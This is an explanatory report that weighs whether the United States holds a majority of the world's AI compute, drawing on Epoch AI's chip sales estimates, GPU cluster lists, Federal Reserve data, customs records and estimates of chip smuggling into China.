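# Whether the United States already holds a majority of the world's AI compute

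## What is counted, and what it means for a country to hold compute

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips built to train and run AI models. By every main published measure, more than half of it is in the United States or held by American companies, and the dispute is over what that majority means. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also measured GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that can work together, and found about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. All of these figures come from Epoch AI, though it used different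 evidence for each: customs records, company disclosures, and public information about individual clusters.

The figures matter partly because of the majority threshold, a proposal to treat one actor's control of more than half of the world's AI compute as a sign of dangerous power. A country has a national majority if, by a stated measure, more than half of the world's AI compute is attributed to it. A national majority meets the threshold only if the country counts as one actor.

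### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* ranks them as the most important physical input to AI.

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a vast amount of data, which can use thousands of chips for weeks. More compute allows bigger training runs and more of the experiments that come before them. A developer with the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

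Models need chips even after they are trained, because each answer takes computing time. The stock of chips therefore limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Running models to serve users, called inference, took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and research and training took the rest. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A country's compute thus affects both how good its models are and how much work they can do.

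### Putting unlike chips on one scale

Counting chips would be a poor way to compare countries, because the fastest chips on the market do many times the work of the slowest. Epoch AI instead converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), using the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as the unit:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of that chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

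Speed here means operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a fast, low-precision format that major developers now use widely for both training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most figures in this field, gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. The other ratios below follow from Epoch AI's published quarterly estimates.

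| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |

Comparing countries by number of chips, without converting to H100e, would badly overstate how much computing power China has bought. In the first quarter of 2025, by the same estimates, Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200s, then its flagship, and about 362,000 H20s, a heavily downgraded chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The H20s amounted to 70 percent of the B200s by number, but only about 4 percent in H100e (54,000 against 1.3 million).

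H100e relies on specifications on paper, and real performance can fall short of them by different amounts for different chips. For some Chinese chips, even the paper figure is partly a guess. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it is about double the 16-bit speed. A deeper problem is that raw speed is only part of what makes a chip good at running models. Memory and the links between chips matter too, as Li (2026) argues in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, while plain computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. How far this would shift national shares depends on who holds the newer and better-connected chips. H100e is a reasonable common scale for judging who has more than half of the world's compute, but a rougher guide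 to how much useful work each side gets done.

### The world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100e of AI compute had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that about 20 million chips had shipped by then, but the two numbers are close only by coincidence. Its earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the compute sold at "more than 15 million" H100e, when the Nvidia data ran only to October.

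Most chip companies do not publish how many chips they sell, so the estimate starts from revenue. For example, AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, reported $3.86 billion of data center revenue for the last quarter of 2024, which also includes sales of ordinary processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) attributes about 47 percent of this revenue, or roughly $1.8 billion, to AI chips. It splits that sum among the models on sale and divides each part by an estimated price, around $12,500 for the main model, the MI300X. This gives about 115,000 MI300Xs, 52,000 of a cheaper related model and a few thousand older chips. Weighted by speed, these chips total roughly 205,000 H100e.

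Nvidia matters far more, since it accounts for about two-thirds of world capacity. The method is the same, but the evidence is better because the company reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter ($102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025) and its executives comment in some detail on which chips brought it in. The model's estimates can also be checked against a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell error matters more because each of those chips counts for about 2.5 H100e. If the disclosed Blackwells were all of the standard kind, the two errors together leave the model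 only about 7 percent too low, which is quite good agreement for a figure inferred from revenue and prices.

For the other designers Epoch AI takes whatever route the evidence allows:

- Google gets its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom. The estimate starts from what Broadcom tells investors about its AI revenue and divides Google's part by a price built up from production costs and Broadcom's margin.
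- For Amazon, You and colleagues first reasoned outward from two large campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them, which they took to be around half of all that Amazon had deployed. The method now rests mainly on a volume that Amazon itself disclosed.
- Huawei's numbers come from outside analysts, who disagree. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000 chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave just 200,000, possibly on a narrower definition.
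- Cambricon, a second Chinese designer and a later addition to the database, publishes its unit sales across all product lines in its annual report.

The 90 percent confidence intervals for particular chips and quarters mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the middle estimate. The Huawei dispute has little effect on the world total, even though it looks large next to those intervals. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2025 is 530,000 H100e, while the world added about 13 million that year. The dispute matters much more for China's share.

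Sales figures also include chips that have not been installed yet. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The delay affects the American share only if American buyers install their chips faster or slower than everyone else.

All of these totals are almost a year old, and the market is growing quickly. Juniewicz and You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find this slowdown statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

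That rate describes additions, which can grow at a different pace from the total. The total tripled in 2025, from a little under 7 million H100e to 20 million. If additions in 2026 have kept to the trend, they will come to about 33 million H100e and take the total past 50 million by the end of the year, though this is a rough extrapolation. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), a trade press report, implies a somewhat higher total. It reports that more than 60 very large data centers, some in operation and some under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. These figures imply a total of 44 million, compared with the roughly 33 million that the trend would suggest for the middle of the year. But the 12 million may include halls that are still empty, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the total is above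 the trend.

Two-thirds of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year. Old chips add little to the total, so Epoch AI can leave out retirements without distorting it much. A country's share therefore mostly reflects recent purchases, and it could change a lot within a few years if buying patterns changed.

### Four ways to hold compute

The American share is a simple fraction:

US share = US compute ÷ world compute

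Many errors in the estimates cancel out in the American share of world compute. If Epoch AI has the price of an Nvidia chip wrong, the American and world figures move in the same direction, and the share moves much less. Uncounted compute outside the United States is a more serious source of error. Suppose the measured share is 70 percent. For the true share to be only half, the rest of the world would need to have 70 units of compute for every 30 counted, or 2.3 times the estimate.

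The numerator is harder to define, because a country can hold compute in at least four senses. Share by location counts the chips inside its borders. Share by ownership counts the chips owned by companies headquartered there, wherever the chips are. Share by use counts the computing capacity its companies use, including capacity they rent abroad. The fourth sense is legal authority, a government's power to give orders about the chips, which sales records don't show.

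The same data center can count toward different countries depending on whether compute is assigned by location, ownership or use. For example, an American cloud company might own a data center in Malaysia and rent all of it to a Chinese AI developer. If it held 200,000 H100e, or 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, that 1 percent would belong to Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by use. Each answer is correct, but someone who counted American compute by ownership and Chinese compute by use would count the data center twice.

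The company that uses AI hardware is often not the one that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that much of Google's fleet is unavailable to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to outside customers or needs it for other products. National totals are less sensitive to this, because a rental between two American companies changes neither the American share by ownership nor the American share by use. Only rental across a border, as in the Malaysian case, makes the two shares differ.

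Malaysia, China and the United States would each have some legal authority over that data center. Malaysia governs the site and could in principle close it or cut its power. China governs the tenant, which decides from day to day what the chips compute. The United States governs the owner, and it also sets export controls, the rules on which chips may go to which buyers. It has applied such rules broadly to China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022. It tightened them in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with them, and partly loosened them later that year. A government's authority over compute can therefore change even if the chips' location, owner and tenant stay the same.

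## The count of known GPU clusters

The claim that three-quarters of GPU cluster performance is in the United States comes from a list of individual clusters that Epoch AI published, compiled from public reports. The share is based on where the clusters are, not on who owns or uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) explains how its researchers built the list and what it contained in the spring of 2025.

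### Building the list

A cluster qualifies if it is on a single campus, uses chips suited to training AI models and, when it began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading cluster at the time. This minimum rises as leading clusters grow. It was below 1,000 H100 equivalents until August 2024 and about 2,000 by March 2025.

The team searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and also ran a search for each country and year. The searches turned up more than 20,000 websites. GPT-4o, a language model, extracted the names of clusters and any chip counts. Merging repeated names left about 2,500 candidate clusters, which people then checked by hand. Other entries came from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and from Epoch AI's records of which machines had trained well-known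 models.

Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for clusters in China and Hong Kong. The team keeps their method private because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost their content or served malware. The public version of the list omits the names and links of Chinese clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so outsiders can't check those entries one by one as they can the American ones.

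A cluster's performance is its number of chips times the peak speed the manufacturer advertises for each chip. Some owners publish the number of chips, but the team often had to work it out. The Top500 entry for Jupiter, a public machine in Germany, implies 1,694,592 cores in its ordinary processors. Each processor has 72 cores and is paired with one GPU, so Jupiter has 23,536 GPUs, or about 24,000 H100e. Other counts are much rougher. Microsoft apparently owns a site in Goodyear, Arizona, and rents it to OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 100,000 H100s, based on an outside estimate of how many chips fit in one building and on satellite images of five finished buildings.

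Each entry also has a status (working, planned or closed) and a grade for certainty, from "confirmed" to "unlikely". Before calculating national shares, Pilz and colleagues removed everything that was doubtful, redundant or not yet working:

| Entries removed | Number removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| None (the full list) | 0 | 825 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
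| Possible duplicates (more than a 25 percent chance) | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | 36 | 598 |
| Certainty below "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not yet working | 113 | 470 |

The totals include an expanded cluster only once. Colossus, the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, has one entry for its first 100,000 chips and another for the total of 200,000 it had by February 2025. The first entry is removed from the totals when the second is added.

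The last step is to assign each cluster a country, using the owner's announcement or press coverage. According to Epoch AI, 95 percent of clusters have a known country and 74 percent have a more exact location. Some of these assignments have weak support. Oracle announced in November 2024 that customers could rent clusters of up to 65,536 H200 chips. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that Oracle built one of that size, but has not identified its site. It counts the cluster as American and maps it to a point in Kansas shared by many other American entries. The Oracle and Goodyear clusters together made up about a fifth of the American total in March 2025.

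### The result in 2025

As of March 2025, about 75 percent of the 470 remaining clusters' performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The American clusters totaled 850,000 H100e, the Chinese clusters 110,000 and the European Union's 50,000.

These numbers do not quite match, since 850,000 is nearly eight times 110,000 while 75 percent is only five times 15 percent. The percentages compare clusters by their speed on 16-bit numbers, for which the list has the most data, while the H100e figures use the fastest format on record for each cluster. Several Chinese entries list a 16-bit speed but no 8-bit speed, which halves the H100e figure for a chip that, like the H100, works twice as fast in 8-bit. The percentages therefore give China a larger share than the H100e figures do.

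Epoch AI's update for May 2025 uses the 417 clusters with a known country, start date and 16-bit speed. It gives the United States 74.5 percent, China 14.1 percent, the European Union 4.8 percent, Norway 1.8 percent and Japan 1.4 percent, with 3.5 percent for everyone else. The shares of small countries depend on a few announcements, and Norway ranks above Japan mostly because of one cloud company's cluster of 16,384 H100s northwest of Oslo.

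Pilz and colleagues also sorted clusters by type of owner. Companies held less than 40 percent of performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The remainder has mixed ownership or funding. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 the largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million for El Capitan.

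Pilz and colleagues think the shift from public to private ownership explains much of the American lead. When governments and universities owned the big machines, Britain, Germany and Japan had a substantial share. Once companies began buying chips to train and sell AI models, the computing power went mainly to the United States, whose companies already led in cloud computing and AI research. The American majority is therefore mostly private property, and a handful of large firms own the greater part of it.

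### When the American share passed half

Earlier shares are less certain than the 2025 figure. Pilz and colleagues put the United States at about 70 percent and China at about 20 percent at the start of 2019. In their data, China's share then rose to about 40 percent by the start of 2022 before falling, but they are not sure whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

A monthly series is available in the data tables for the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. Its staff added up the capacity of the clusters on Epoch AI's list, country by country. Dividing each country's capacity by the world total gives these shares:

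| Month | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 40% | 40% |
| January 2021 | 40% | 35% |
| January 2022 | 38% | 37% |
| May 2022 | 58% | 25% |
| January 2023 | 50% | 29% |
| January 2024 | 64% | 16% |
| July 2024 | 48% | 28% |
| December 2024 | 62% | 23% |
| July 2025 | 69% | 18% |

In this series, the American share first passed half in May 2022. It stayed within a few percentage points of half until the summer of 2023, then rose, before dipping just below half in July and August 2024. It remained above half from September 2024 to the end of the series.

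The early figures deserve little trust. The clusters on this list totaled only 18 quintillion operations per second worldwide in January 2020, so one machine could noticeably change a country's share. The Summit supercomputer had about 3.5 quintillion, but the Federal Reserve's table of existing capacity seems to leave it out, perhaps because Oak Ridge has since retired it. Including Summit would raise the American share for that month from 40 to 49 percent, still far below the 70 percent that Pilz and colleagues give for a year earlier.

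The later figures are more reliable but still cruder than the paper's. The Federal Reserve's totals include clusters in both countries that Pilz and colleagues filter out. China's total, for example, rises by 40 quintillion in July 2024, exactly the size of a Chinese entry that Epoch AI marks as not being a single cluster. The American total rises by 198 quintillion in February 2025, when the enlarged Colossus was added without subtracting the 99 quintillion already counted for the original. Such differences help explain why the American share is 69 percent in the Federal Reserve's data for July 2025 but 75 percent in the paper's for March. Either way, the share had been close to or above half since the spring of 2022, and was well above half by the end of 2024.

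### Why a partial count can still give a fair share

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the list behind this count covers only 10 to 20 percent of world cluster performance. It contained about 1.2 million chips in early 2025, while public estimates of production up to then add up to between 9.6 and 13.1 million. Eight large companies reportedly owned a total of 2.1 to 2.5 million chips, and the list included about 340,000 of those.

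A share is a ratio, so low coverage does no harm by itself. If the list captures 15 percent of American performance and 15 percent of everyone else's, the share comes out right. It comes out wrong if coverage is uneven. Starting from the measured 75 percent, the true share is

true US share = 75 ÷ (75 + 25 × r)

where r is the fraction of American performance on the list divided by the fraction of the rest of the world's performance on it. If American clusters are twice as likely to be on the list, r is 2 and the true share is 60 percent. The majority disappears when r reaches 3. If American clusters are the harder ones to find, r is below 1 and the true share is above 75 percent.

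A large sample doesn't make this list representative. A poll of a thousand people can represent a country because the pollster picks them at random, but this list contains only clusters that owners announced or journalists found. The case for the 75 percent figure depends on whether American clusters were more likely to be announced or found, and by how much.

At first sight it did. The list includes 43 percent of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned, 14 to 25 percent of Microsoft's, and about 23 percent of the chips of CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The figure is 3 percent for the Chinese company ByteDance and zero for Tencent. The list also includes only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. If those figures were typical, r would be far above 3.

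But they compare chips of known types, and the list gives many Chinese clusters a total performance but no chip type. So Pilz and colleagues also checked the list against an estimate of China's total 16-bit computing capacity by IDC, a market research firm. For the years 2020 to 2024, the list had 14, 12, 13, 10 and 20 percent of IDC's total. This is close to the 15 percent they found for large companies, which are mostly American. IDC's total probably includes some capacity outside AI clusters, so the real coverage of Chinese clusters may be a little higher.

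They also looked for the clusters used for the largest known training runs. The list has a confirmed or plausible cluster for about half of the 25 largest runs worldwide, and for about two-thirds of the largest Chinese ones. This check is weaker because many of the matches are guesses, but it gives no sign that Chinese clusters are harder to find.

The gaps on the American side are large too. Google had probably made more than 4 million TPUs by the end of 2024, and the list includes less than 4 percent of them. It also includes hardly any of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. These companies use such chips in their own data centers, so they have less reason to advertise them than Nvidia has to advertise its customers' clusters. Governments tend to announce their machines, so a list made from announcements will favor countries where the state owns more of the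 computing power, which was not the case in the United States by 2025.

Chinese owners have had their own reasons not to disclose their clusters. In the years around 2020, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500. Owners also have an obvious reason to hide chips that reached China illegally. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. IDC's total for China that year is equivalent to roughly 730,000 H100s, measured by 16-bit speed. If 100,000 H100s were smuggled in and IDC missed all of them, adding them would raise China's total by about 14 percent and barely change the American share.

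The Federal Reserve's staff are more cautious about China. They describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque. They give no Chinese figure for the first half of 2025, and only one for July. The warning is fair, but with 75 percent of measured capacity in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent elsewhere, China's capacity would have to be 4.3 times its measured size, beyond the undercount that affects every country, for the American share to fall to half.

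A harsher test assumes the worst ends of the coverage estimate, with the list capturing 20 percent of American performance and only 10 percent of everyone else's. Then r is 2, and the United States still has 60 percent. Nobody has checked the list's coverage of countries other than the United States and China, so Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia are the weakest part of the argument. But the list would have to be missing a great deal of computing power in those regions to change the result, since their clusters made up only about a tenth of the total.

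Epoch AI says that individual countries' shares could easily be wrong by five percentage points or more. Leaving out a single cluster, Colossus, would have lowered the American share in March 2025 to about 70 percent. The list is good evidence that well over half of cluster performance was in the United States in early 2025, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish between, say, 70 and 75 percent.

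### Planned sites counted as working ones

The list also includes unbuilt clusters, and a widely repeated ranking went wrong by counting them. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, from the Texas data center company TRG Datacenters, ranks countries by total AI computing power using 746 entries from Epoch AI's list. It puts the United States at 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates at 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia at 7.2 million. China comes seventh with 400,000, behind South Korea, France and India.

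TRG's totals cannot measure working computers. The ranking was already circulating in August 2025, yet its ten leading countries add up to about 79 million H100e, roughly four times the world total at the end of that year. Its figure for the United Arab Emirates alone exceeds the world total.

TRG's chip counts point to the same problem. TRG credits the Emirates with about 188,000 AI chips, which would mean each chip is worth 123 H100e, when even a B200 is worth only 2.5.

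Epoch AI's entries show where the numbers came from. TRG describes no step that removes planned sites, and the planned entries account for nearly everything outside China:

| Country | TRG's total (H100e) | Largest planned entries on Epoch AI's list (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | about 38 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 22.8 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
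| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| China | 0.4 million | 0.1 million |

A single entry accounts for 20 million H100e of the Emirati total. It is the second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi, due for completion in 2030. Epoch AI derived the figure from the site's planned electricity supply of 5 gigawatts and calls it a very rough estimate. Two earlier stages of the campus add 2.75 million, although the 20 million figure appears to include them already. Half of the American total also comes from a single entry, a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI grades "unlikely".

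China's low rank has the same cause. The list includes few planned Chinese clusters with a stated size, so TRG was in effect comparing China's working clusters with those that other countries hope to have in 2030. Among working clusters, China is a clear second.

Counting planned clusters along with working ones made the American share look much smaller than it was. The United States has half of TRG's total but three-quarters of the working clusters. The error still spread. Combs (2025), in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*, reported the ranking as news in an Emirati paper, and a chart on the data graphics site Voronoi (2025) presented the American total as nearly half of global compute.

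The Federal Reserve's staff used the same list but put planned capacity in a separate table, which leaves out China for lack of information. If every project in the table went ahead on schedule, the American share of capacity outside China would be about 87 percent at the end of 2026 and 54 percent at the end of 2030. Most of the growth in 2030 comes from the same two entries, the Abu Dhabi campus and the Meta rumor. The table records ambitions as of mid-2025 and is a poor forecast.

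### Counting sites instead of capacity

Other researchers count places where AI computing is available. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) is a census of the largest cloud companies' cloud regions, the areas where a company offers computing from its own data centers. It sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud AI compute.

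*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) extends the same team's work by distinguishing where computing is located from the nationality of the companies that own the data centers. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* quotes the Oxford finding that only 34 countries host public AI compute, and only 24 have the kind suited to training.

These counts measure something different from Epoch AI's. A government can use them to see whether its researchers could rent suitable chips at home, but a country with one small region scores the same as a country with one enormous region. As the OECD's *AI compute* explains, a region contains one or more zones, and each zone may have one or more data centers, so the number of regions is a poor guide to the number of chips. The counts also leave out clusters that companies keep for their own use, such as Colossus.

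Counting sites can be misleading. By TRG's tally, Epoch AI's list has 230 entries for China and 187 for the United States, so China would lead by number of clusters, with about a fifth of the American computing performance. Counts can also mislead in America's favor. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index of 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But that figure includes buildings of all sizes, and many data centers have little to do with AI. The Oxford work is more useful for distinguishing territory from ownership than as evidence of who has more than half of the world's AI compute.

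### An old figure quoted as current

In early 2026, *The AI Weekly* (2026), a briefing from the Japanese bank MUFG, still stated that the United States "currently controls about 75%" of the world's frontier AI compute, with 15 percent for China. It cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and describes the data as estimates for 2025 and 2026, but the shares match those Epoch AI published for May 2025. The briefing also presents shares by location as shares of control, which Epoch AI's list does not measure.

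Epoch AI has since retired the dataset and directs readers to a newer database of AI data centers. The dataset's age matters more than it would for most statistics, because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. Most of the chips that existed when MUFG wrote had not been made when Pilz and colleagues did their count.

The figure may still hold for 2026, although new purchases could in principle have overturned it. Suppose the United States had three-quarters of the nearly 7 million H100e that existed at the end of 2024. Its share would have fallen to half by the end of 2025 only if it received less than about 37 percent of the 13 million added that year, which would be a sharp break with the pattern in customs records.

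## Tracing chips to countries through customs records

The cluster list depends on owners announcing their machines and journalists finding them, but chips for unannounced machines still have to go through customs. Factories in Taiwan do the final stage of manufacturing for nearly all advanced AI chips, so almost every data center elsewhere has to import them, and each border crossing leaves a record of the goods' type, value and destination.

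Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, combines customs data from around the world with estimates of domestic production. From this data, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Both figures are shares by location, like the 75 percent from the cluster list, but they are based on almost entirely different evidence.

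### From a shipment to computing power

An AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon, usually a processor in one or more parts with stacks of fast memory beside it. TSMC joins them into a single package with a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI tracks CoWoS as one of three critical components of AI chip supply, along with silicon wafers and memory. A processor made in another country still passes through Taiwan if TSMC packages it there. Taiwan's export records therefore cover nearly all the AI chips available outside China.

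Customs offices have no category for AI chips, and the "semiconductors" category greatly understates how many chips the United States imports. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reasons that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so its net imports should be around 15 percent of world production. Its official chip imports in 2023 were only $40 billion, or 3 percent of the world total. Most of the missing chips arrive inside finished goods, which customs offices file under other codes.

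AI chips mostly travel on circuit boards or in complete servers, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used three customs codes that cover servers, graphics cards and their parts. The importing and exporting countries can classify the same goods differently. The United States and Taiwan both recorded about $13 billion of trade under such codes in July 2025, but American officials put most of it under one code while Taiwanese officials put more under each of the other two. Adding the codes together avoids much of this problem. The total still includes ordinary servers without AI chips, so an estimate has to subtract them.

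Many chips also stop on the way to their destination. Factories in Mexico build Taiwanese components into servers, mainly for American buyers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan grew 169 percent in 2025 and were still growing at 146 percent in the year to June 2026, with servers leading the increase. Taiwan now supplies 13.4 percent of Mexico's imports, up from 2.1 percent in 2019.

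Suppose $8 billion of boards leave Taiwan for Mexico, where a factory builds them into $10 billion of servers and ships them to Texas. The chips should be counted once, in the United States. Counting only the first shipment would credit Mexico with $8 billion of AI compute it doesn't have, and adding the two shipments together would give $18 billion of hardware when there is only $10 billion.

If an American company imports boards, builds servers in California and sells them to a data center in Malaysia, the re-exported chips have to be subtracted from the American total. AEI also points out that United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate territories, so a chip re-exported to Shenzhen through Hong Kong appears as an export twice.

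What remains after these corrections is a sum of money for each country, and money is a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* includes a price and a speed for each chip in its sales data, and the compute that a billion dollars buys follows from those:

| Chip | Estimated price | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 12,500 |
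| Huawei Ascend 910B | $15,000 | 24,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 40,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 106,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 168,000 |

A billion dollars of Trainium2s contains more than 13 times the compute of a billion dollars of H20s. (Amazon designs the Trainium2 for itself and avoids Nvidia's profit margin.) Turning customs values into compute therefore requires knowing which chips were in the boxes:

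H100e = customs value ÷ value per chip as shipped × H100e per chip

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per GPU. The value per GPU is higher than the price of the chip alone because a server also has memory, networking parts and a case.

The last step is to add chips that never crossed a border. Ascend chips that Huawei makes and installs in China leave no import record, so the estimate for China needs a separate figure for domestic production. That figure is the least certain input, because estimates of Huawei's 2025 output from outside analysts and the US Commerce Department differ so widely.

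### The American share has been rising

The United States took 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, the most recent period, compared with an average of 72 percent, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimates. The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its figures deserve a little caution, but its 72 and 10 percent figures match those Epoch AI published.

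The two American figures imply a US share of about 68 percent up to the end of 2025. This assumes that the world had 20 million H100e at that point and about 33 million by the middle of 2026, as the sales trend suggests, so that roughly 40 percent of the compute in the 72 percent figure is from 2026. A 68 percent share is lower than the cluster list's 75 percent but still well above half, so the very large purchases of 2025 would not have ended the American majority.

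The customs estimate is most useful outside the United States and China, where nobody had checked the cluster list's coverage. A chip in Norway or Abu Dhabi had to leave Taiwan, so it should appear in customs records even if its owner never announced it. The customs figures put 72 percent in the United States and 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else, compared with roughly 10 percent on the cluster list. The list probably missed a good deal of compute in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia, but not enough to change the finding that the United States holds a majority.

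### Why China has more of the chips than of the compute

China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, as 何 also reports, but only about 10 percent of the compute. These figures are consistent if the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

Sales from January to September 2024, again from Epoch AI, show how this comes about. Nvidia made the H20 for China, and Huawei sells its Ascends mainly there:

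| Chip | Number sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,991,000 | 1,991,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 637,000 | 95,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 300,000 | 106,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 37,500 | 29,000 |

There were almost half as many H20s and Ascends combined as H100s and H200s, but the H20s and Ascends had only 12 percent as much compute. Huawei's Ascends added more compute than the H20s, with about half as many chips.

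Nvidia slowed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and Huawei's chips are slower partly because related rules keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. The choice between the two measures makes little difference to whether the United States holds a majority. China has less than a fifth of the world's stock even when a weak chip counts as much as a strong one.

### How much compute smugglers have moved

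Smuggling is the main reason to doubt a customs-based figure for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time, and about as much as xAI had.

About three-quarters of this arrived in 2025. Smugglers also favor fast chips. The estimated 280,000 chips smuggled that year provided 480,000 H100e of compute, because roughly half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Smuggled hardware is therefore a small share of China's chips but a much larger share of its compute.

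Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It looked at chips that disappear from legal supply chains, which it calls diversion, and at the market for banned chips inside China, which it calls resale. A smuggled chip normally has to go through both, so the two estimates should be similar.

For diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that:

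- American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker in California, diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. That is about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.
- Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more GPUs that Megaspeed imported. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e.

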